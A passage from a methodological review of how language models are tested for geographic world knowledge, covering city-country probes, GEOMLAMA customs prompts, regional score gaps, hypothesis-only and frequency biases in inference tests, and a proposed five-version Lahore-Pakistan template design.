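|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 0.67 | 0.51 | 84.9 |
| BERT base | 0.48 | 0.69 | 85.6 |
| BERT large | 0.59 | 0.70 | 87.3 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.47 | 0.70 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.52 | 0.71 | 84.3 |
| GPT-2 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 80.8 |

Word2vec did best on coordinates, perhaps because its vectors came from a much larger body of text. Larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did better than smaller ones. Average errors were still between 2,500 and 5,000 km, which is small enough to suggest a continent but too large to identify a country. Lahore, for example, is only about 25 km from the Indian border, so even a small error could place it in India.

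A model could still know that Lahore is in Pakistan without coordinates, by storing a link between the two names. Liétard and colleagues found some sign of this when they compared the activations for pairs of cities. In BERT large, the average similarity was 0.77 for cities in the same country and 0.65 for others, on a scale where identical directions score 1. In RoBERTa large, from the model family with the best score on the world templates, the averages were 0.94 and 0.93. RoBERTa may still have the information despite the small gap, because its activations for all the cities are alike and even a slight difference may be usable.

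### Customs in five countries and five languages

Other geographic knowledge is about what people in a country usually do. *GEOMLAMA* (Yin, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tests knowledge of such things as the colour of a traditional wedding dress, the staple food and which side of the car the driver sits on. Annotators from the United States, China, India, Iran and Kenya helped write its 3,125 fill-in-the-blank prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi, Persian and Swahili. A model chooses from a list that includes the right answers for all five countries, so it has to connect the answer with the country named.

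"White" might win for every country simply because it is a common word. To correct for this, Yin and colleagues scored each answer *e* as

s(*e*) = l(*e*) − l′(*e*)

where l is the average log probability of the answer's pieces when the prompt names the country and l′ is the same average without the country. The best answer is thus the one that naming India or Kenya makes more likely.

Most of the 11 multilingual models got 30% to 40% right, between 2 and 15 points above random guessing. Larger models were only slightly better, with a gap of at most 2.4 points between the largest and smallest versions within three model families. When the prompts left out the country, most models' answers matched Indian customs more often than American ones, so the models had no general bias towards the United States.

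A country's main language usually wasn't the best one for questions about it. Persian worked best for the United States with all 11 models, and English most often worked best for China and India. Iran was the only country whose native language worked best. Yin and colleagues suggest that people rarely write down what everyone around them knows, so an Indian writer has little reason to mention which side of the car drivers sit on.

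Their evidence for this explanation is weak. English Wikipedia mentions China, rice and staple food together in 25 sentences, and Chinese Wikipedia in only 3. But English Wikipedia has 7.6 times as many sentences, so the two rates are almost equal, and a count of 3 is too small to support much. The prompts also cover only 16 topics, and differences in translation or in the length of the answer words might favour one language.

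### Regional gaps in newer models

No one appears to have published results for current models on the suite's knowledge templates. The published template scores are for models released between 2018 and 2020, the newest being DeBERTa. A new run would take little work, because Microsoft's release includes a notebook that generates every template. Current models would probably do very well on the city facts. GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored at least 95% of the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and the countries of large cities are among the facts most often stated in print.

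Recent tests use harder geographic questions and often compare regions, but their results conflict. Several found differences between regions that would be expected if models know less about places that appear less often in their training text. In *ListQA* (2026), a test of facts that come in lists, models from every family did worst on questions about Africa and Asia. Those questions hardly affect the overall score, because 78% of the material is about North America.

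*Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2025) tests whether models can reconstruct routes and reports gaps of up to 50% between Africa and North America for Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. GPT-4.1 did unusually well in South Asia, where most of the routes were hiking trails in Bhutan. *Mitigating Geospatial Knowledge Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports weaker results for Cairo, Kabul and Sucre than for New York.

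Two other tests suggest the opposite. In *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025), Llama 3 70B did best on questions about time and place that involved African countries, and there was no clear pattern by income or population. The model may have done better on African countries partly because most of them have a single time zone and don't change their clocks. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026), Velvet 14B answered 66% of questions about Africa correctly and 59% of those about Europe. Apertus 8B scored 68% and 59%.

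These comparisons use different questions for each region, so a gap in scores may come from the questions rather than the model. The trivia set has 4,288 questions about Europe but only 341 about Africa. If the questions about Africa cover well-known facts and those about Europe include more obscure ones, a model could score higher on Africa while knowing less about it.

The question format also matters. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) compares models' knowledge of regional words. For most models, countries that ranked high with yes-no questions did not consistently rank high with multiple-choice questions.

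A city-country template would make regional comparisons fairer, because the wording and the relation are the same for every region. A test builder could pair African and European cities of similar population with their own country and with a neighbouring one, and run the items in both formats. A gap that remained in both would be much better evidence that the model knows less about one region.

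## Correct answers that do not depend on the tested fact

A model can score close to 100% on a template by giving the same answer to every instance. Tarunesh and colleagues wrote two templates that compare distances between cities, one with a true hypothesis (entailment) and one with a false hypothesis (contradiction). BERT scored 99.5% on the first and 0.8% on the second. A tester who ran only the first would have concluded that BERT can compare distances.

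Birth years produced the same pattern. In one example, the premise is that Grace was born in 2004 and Susan in 1998, and the hypothesis is that Susan was born before Grace. The table gives accuracy in percent for three such pairs of templates.

| Templates | BERT, entailment | BERT, contradiction | RoBERTa, entailment | RoBERTa, contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| distances between cities | 99.5 | 0.8 | 88.9 | 49.7 |
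| born "before" or "after" | 2.7 | 95.8 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| born "earlier" or "later than" | 93.0 | 0.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

BERT did well on contradictions with "before" and on entailments with "earlier than", although the two wordings mean the same.

These accuracies don't show which wrong label a model chose. If BERT answered "neutral" whenever it missed a contradiction, it treated the two kinds of pair differently. A more informative measure is the share of "entailment" answers when entailment is right, minus the share when contradiction is right. A model that always gives the same answer scores zero. On distances, RoBERTa scores at least 88.9 − 50.3 = 38.6 points, while BERT could score as low as 0.3.

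The Lahore template, as printed, has only the label entailment, so a model that accepts any country for any city would score 100%. Adding contradictions about other cities is not enough. If the entailed pairs used large cities and the contradicted pairs used small towns, a model could label every pair correctly by accepting any country for a familiar place and rejecting any country for an unfamiliar one, without knowing where any of them is. Each city therefore has to appear with both its own country and a wrong one, and the model should get credit for the city only if it labels both pairs correctly. Random guessing among three labels would earn that credit one time in nine.

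### Word cues and revealing hypotheses

A single word can also determine a model's answer, as with the tendency described earlier to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Even RoBERTa showed this tendency, although it labelled every instance correctly when the same premise was paired with an entailed hypothesis without "not".

If a test's contradictions are made by adding "not", a model can label them correctly by treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Given that Patrick lives in Lahore, such a model would correctly reject "Patrick does not live in Pakistan" even if it had never come across Lahore. Test builders can avoid this problem by naming a wrong country instead.

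*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces such cues to the way crowd workers write hypotheses. One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock. The worker wrote the entailed hypothesis by making the description vaguer ("at least three people"), the neutral one by adding a purpose (she was providing for her family), and the contradiction by saying that she was "not" taking money. A simple classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the hypotheses predicted the labels well without any premises.

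Later classifiers could also often label a pair from the hypothesis alone. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a small pretrained network labelled 88.3% of SNLI pairs correctly with the premise and 69.4% without it. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same weakness in hypotheses written by language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses performed better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models seem to write in similar ways. Using several chat models to draft a template suite may therefore not remove the cues that reveal the label.

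*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that an interesting inference should depend on both the premise and the hypothesis. It grants that a system that judges a hypothesis from world knowledge may show a kind of language understanding, but not the kind that NLI is meant to test.

A template's fact table can create cues even though the template's wording is fixed. Suppose the table has 50 cities, ten of them in India and the others in 40 different countries. For each city, the program writes one pair with the right country and one with a wrong country drawn at random from the remaining 40. "India" will appear in ten entailed hypotheses and about one contradicted one. A classifier that answers entailment for India and contradiction for every other country will get about 59 of the 100 pairs right without reading a premise. Shuffling the column of countries until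 no city is matched with its own, then taking the wrong countries from the shuffled column, removes this cue. Each country is then wrong as often as it is right, so a classifier that reads only the hypothesis can do no better than chance.

### Believing the hypothesis

Chat models can judge a hypothesis without its premise, even if they haven't been trained on the dataset, because they may already have read that the hypothesis is true. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this with LLaMA 65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 540B in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*. Their main dataset, Levy/Holt, consists of short sentences that link two names or nouns with a verb phrase. For example, "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", but not the reverse. They used the 1,784 test items where entailment holds in only one direction. In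 half of these, the premise entails the hypothesis.

To measure belief, they showed each model the hypothesis without its premise and asked whether it was true, false or unknown. Before the question, they gave three solved examples: Google bought YouTube (true), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio likes oak trees (unknown), and the sun rises from the west (false). They called a hypothesis attested if the model answered "true". This measure is indirect because they could not search the training text.

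On the original items, GPT-3.5 answered "entailment" for 77.6% of attested hypotheses and 63.6% of the others. Part of that gap could be because entailed hypotheses in the dataset happen to be true more often. The researchers therefore replaced the verb phrase in each premise with a random one that fitted the same kinds of names. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" became "George Bush resided in Texas", but the hypothesis was still that he is a politician from Texas. Since a hypothesis must not follow from knowledge alone, almost every "entailment" answer to the new items is wrong.

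GPT-3.5 gave that answer for 41.3% of the attested hypotheses, which it had judged true, and 18.8% of the others, a ratio of 2.2. The ratio was 1.9 for LLaMA and 2.0 for PaLM. LLaMA and PaLM were trained only to predict text, so the bias must come from pretraining. Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether the statements were true barely helped, as the two rates fell only to 39.0% and 17.6%.

Some of the random premises entailed their hypotheses by accident. When the researchers checked the items by hand, 9.6% were entailments, 86.6% were not, and 3.8% were undecidable. If the accidental entailments were spread evenly and GPT-3.5 accepted them all, removing them would raise its ratio from 2.2 to about 3.4. If half the hypotheses were attested and all the accidental entailments fell among them, they could explain 19 of the 22.5 percentage points between the two rates. Such an uneven split is unlikely,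 but the accidental entailments still make the ratio less exact.

McKenna and colleagues then divided the original items by whether the model's belief about the hypothesis pointed to the right label. "Google bought YouTube" entails "Google owns YouTube", which is also true, so a model that relies on its belief answers correctly. When the pair is reversed, "Google bought YouTube" is still true but doesn't follow from "Google owns YouTube", so the same model answers incorrectly. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, rescaled so that random answers get 0 and perfect ones get 100. In the last two columns of the table, labels such as "location X" replace the names.

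| Model | Belief helps | Belief misleads | Belief helps, names hidden | Belief misleads, names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

GPT-3.5 was a good classifier on one part of the dataset and little better than chance on the other. Hiding the names left a gap of 48 points between the two parts, even though GPT-3.5 then affirmed only two of the hypotheses, so belief in particular facts can't explain the remaining gap. The items may differ in other ways, such as how general their verbs are. The gap was smaller on the first PASCAL dataset, where GPT-3.5 scored 84.6 against 47.5 and PaLM scored 87.1 against 83.4.

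Strong recent models are much less susceptible to a related bias, at least on syllogisms. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares syllogisms whose validity matches intuition with syllogisms whose validity conflicts with it. Llama 3.2 3B was right on 82.0% of the first kind and 35.2% of the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 100.0% and 98.6%, and GPT-OSS 20B on 99.2% and 98.4%. However, a syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, so a model can ignore all other knowledge. In a knowledge template, the model has to use one outside fact while disregarding what it believes about the conclusion.

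Template builders could copy the design of a 2026 syllogism competition. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), which describes one entry, reports that the 960 syllogisms are balanced between valid and invalid and between believable and unbelievable. The score is accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + CE)), where CE measures how much believability affects the answers, so a model that relies on believability loses points even if its accuracy is high.

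### Changing the names

If the models recognised remembered statements by the names in them, they should answer "entailment" less often when the names change. McKenna and colleagues tested this by replacing the names with others of the same type, which leaves the right label unchanged. For example, "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and "Helsinki exports tons of Granny Smith apples" still entails "Helsinki exports Granny Smith apples". The table gives recall, the percentage of entailed items that each model labelled as entailment. Rare and common names come from the bottom and top 5% by frequency in a collection of news text.

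| Names | LLaMA | GPT-3.5 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 68.4 | 92.3 | 76.2 |
| type labels ("location X") | 66.9 | 75.7 | 50.8 |
| rare names | 63.8 | 66.5 | 58.7 |
| common names | 53.7 | 55.3 | 52.4 |

GPT-3.5's recall fell from 92.3% to 55.3% with other well-known names. The researchers conclude that names act as an index to memorised statements, and that the more training text a model has seen about a name, the worse it is at making new inferences about it. Another explanation for the low recall with well-known names is that the new sentences sound false. A model trained on text about Helsinki may treat the claim that the city exports apples as unlikely, but have no information about an obscure village that would make the same claim seem false.

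The drop in recall overstates how much worse the models became at telling entailments from non-entailments. Half of the items are entailments, so recall and precision together give the error rate on the other half. With the original names, GPT-3.5's precision was 62.4%, which means that it wrongly accepted about 56% of the non-entailments. With common names, its precision was 68.8%, and it wrongly accepted only about 25%. Its accuracy over all items fell from 68% to 65%. The same calculation gives a loss of about 4 points for LLaMA and 8 for PaLM. The common names mostly made GPT-3.5 answer "entailment" less often, whether or not that was the right answer. On a template whose only label is entailment, the same change would lower accuracy by 37 points and look like a lack of knowledge.

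### Common and rare words

Models also tend to answer "entailment" when the hypothesis uses a more common expression than the premise. This answer is often correct, because inferences usually go from a specific term to a general one, and general terms are more common. For example, anyone who sprints also runs, and "run" is a more common verb than "sprint". McKenna and colleagues estimated frequencies from Google's counts of words in books and left out the third of items where premise and hypothesis were about equally common. They used random premises and replaced names with type labels. LLaMA, GPT-3.5 and PaLM were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 times as likely to answer "entailment" wrongly when the premise was the rarer expression as when it was the more common one.

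Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, found the same preference in newer models and showed that training on inference data can strengthen it. Llama 3 8B scored 74.0 out of 100 on items where the more common expression pointed to the right label, and 61.7 on items where it pointed to the wrong one. After training on a set of valid but counterfactual inferences, it scored 85.2 on the first group and 62.5 on the second, so almost all of the improvement was on items where the shortcut works. The cue is weak in MNLI, where verbs in entailed hypotheses are only about 5% more frequent than those in their premises.

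Cheng and colleagues also compared pairs of narrower and wider verbs in WordNet, such as "whisper" and "talk", and found that the wider verbs were about three times as frequent. If the preference for more common words extends to nouns, it will support the right answer in a membership template, where the step from "x is a robin" to "x is a bird" leads to the more common word. It will oppose the right answer in an inheritance template, where the step from "Birds have dorvase" to "Robins have dorvase" leads to the rarer word. A model could then look better at category membership than at inheritance, even though both depend on the fact that robins are birds.

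City-country templates mostly resemble the membership case, since "Pakistan" is more common in print than "Lahore". A wrong country shows whether a model relies on this difference in frequency, as long as the country's name is common enough too. If a model accepts Pakistan and rejects Tuvalu, its answers may depend only on how common the names are.

### How far an arbitrary name helps

McKenna and colleagues left out datasets about world knowledge because they wanted to test reasoning about the meaning of verbs. On their items, memory can only distract from the right method. A knowledge template is meant to test memory of the background fact, but not of the hypothesis.

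Suppose the premise is that robins have feathers and the hypothesis is that robins are a type of bird. A model can ignore the premise and affirm the hypothesis from memory. Its answer is good evidence that it knows robins are birds, but doesn't show whether it knows that only birds have feathers, which is what the template was written to test. Inheritance templates about real properties have a similar weakness.

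An arbitrary name like "Patrick" avoids this problem because models rarely believe a hypothesis about an arbitrary person, as the results with type labels confirm. When labels replaced the names, LLaMA affirmed 6.2% of the hypotheses, PaLM affirmed 3.9%, and GPT-3.5 affirmed two hypotheses. Models can still use other shortcuts, however.

The model may accept the pair because Lahore and Pakistan often occur together, without having stored that Lahore is in Pakistan. Replacing names with type labels may increase reliance on such cues. In Levy/Holt, this replacement increased the average gap between items where word frequency helped and items where it misled the model from 10 to 16 points.

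First names can also bias the answer. A model may assign a higher probability to someone called Patrick living in Ireland than in Pakistan. If the name list is mostly English, this could lower scores for Asian and African countries and be mistaken for a gap in the model's knowledge of those regions. The builder can draw names from many countries and pair each with every city. A type label such as "Person X" would avoid the problem, but PaLM's recall was lower with type labels than with rare real names, so unnatural wording may itself lower scores.

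### Turning the bias to use

A model's belief in the hypothesis reliably indicates entailment if the premise is true and the model is asked about enough examples. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*. The model names the types of the two things in the premise. It then generates around ten new premises that use the same verb phrase and that it believes are true, and judges whether each entails the matching hypothesis. The method averages the model's confidence scores to decide whether the original premise entails the original hypothesis.

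Several examples are necessary because one can mislead. Owning a product does not entail having bought it, since Google owns the Chrome browser but developed it itself. YouTube alone would suggest otherwise, because Google both owns it and bought it.

On all the one-directional Levy/Holt items, the method raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 23.9 to 35.5 and Llama 3 70B's from 36.7 to 50.9, on the same rescaled measure. On items where relying on belief gives the wrong answer, scores rose from 0.0 to 10.0 for GPT-3.5 and to 23.8 for Llama. On items where it gives the right answer, scores fell from 82.0 to 56.1 for GPT-3.5 and from 81.1 to 69.6 for Llama. The method also strengthened the models' preference for common words, because they chose well-known names for their examples.

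Replacing a made-up person with real people can get more labels right, but it would spoil a test of knowledge. If the Lahore pair named real residents of Lahore instead of Patrick, the model could recall that each of them lives in Pakistan without using the location of the city.

### Familiar and invented documents

A more recent benchmark, *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026), tests whether familiar content helps current models even when the text contains the information they need. The team took the introductions of 100 documents on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictitious versions of every document by replacing people, places, numbers and dates. Rules kept the versions coherent, for example by making the numbers of injured and dead add up to the total casualties. An AI model proposed the invented names, and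 the team checked on Wikipedia and the web that they didn't exist.

All nine models did worse on the fictitious versions. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and the largest drop for any question type was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy over all questions fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made 1.8 times as many errors. More reasoning didn't remove the gap, which for GPT-OSS 20B was 3.1 points at low effort and 4.4 at high effort.

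If the models had recalled the real answers instead of reading the document, their wrong answers on the fictitious versions should often have been those real answers. Only 1.0% to 3.2% of their wrong answers to the reasoning questions were. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that direct recall is not the main cause of the errors. However, a document with no real names contains little to prompt recall of the Apollo programme. Recall could still have helped the models on the original documents, which would also produce a gap between the two versions.

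Unfamiliar names seem to cause some difficulty by themselves. GPT-OSS 20B lost 7.0 points on questions that only required finding an answer in the text, the same as on reasoning questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.1 points on the first kind and 7.8 on the second. For the three models whose results the main text shows, accuracy fell until about half the names and numbers were invented, then partly recovered. A question that puts an invented city in a real country also mixes real and invented names, so a model may fail it for reasons unrelated to geography.

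### Five versions of one template

A builder can test for most of these shortcuts by writing each city into five pairs:

| Version | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | Patrick lives in Lahore. | Patrick lives in Pakistan. | entailment |
| random premise | Patrick has read a book about Lahore. | Patrick lives in Pakistan. | neutral |
| fact stated | Patrick lives in Lahore. Lahore is in Pakistan. | Patrick lives in Pakistan. | entailment |
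| wrong country | Patrick lives in Lahore. | Patrick lives in India. | contradiction |
| invented place | Patrick lives in Tavelmo. | Patrick lives in Pakistan. | neutral |

The random premise keeps the name of the city, so a model that reacts only to the two place names will still accept the hypothesis. The builder should draw these premises from a checked list, because a premise like "Patrick runs a shop in Lahore" would make the hypothesis likely, much like the accidental entailments in Levy/Holt. The wrong country should be a neighbour of similar prominence, because a model that only associates Lahore with South Asia could easily rule out Norway. The version that states the fact shows whether the model can draw the inference at all, as in Talmor and colleagues' comparison. The invented name should not be a real one or sound as if it came from a particular country.

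Different shortcuts lead to different patterns of answers (E for entailment, C for contradiction, N for neutral):

| Model | Original | Random premise | Fact stated | Wrong country | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| has the fact and uses it | E | N | E | C | N |
| always answers "entailment" | E | E | E | E | E |
| accepts any country for any home town | E | N | E | E | E |
| accepts countries associated with the city | E | E | E | E | N |
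| lacks the fact, or doesn't supply it | N | N | E | N | N |

All but the last of these models would score 100% on the original version. Averaging the five versions would still give the third and fifth models 60%, so a city should count as known only if all five answers are right. Blind guessing would get all five right once in 243 attempts.

A model that answers "neutral" whenever a name is unfamiliar will pass the invented-place version for the wrong reason. The tester can detect this by adding "Tavelmo is in Pakistan" to the premise, which changes the correct label to entailment. If a model shows the pattern in the last row, asking it directly where Lahore is will help show whether it has the fact.
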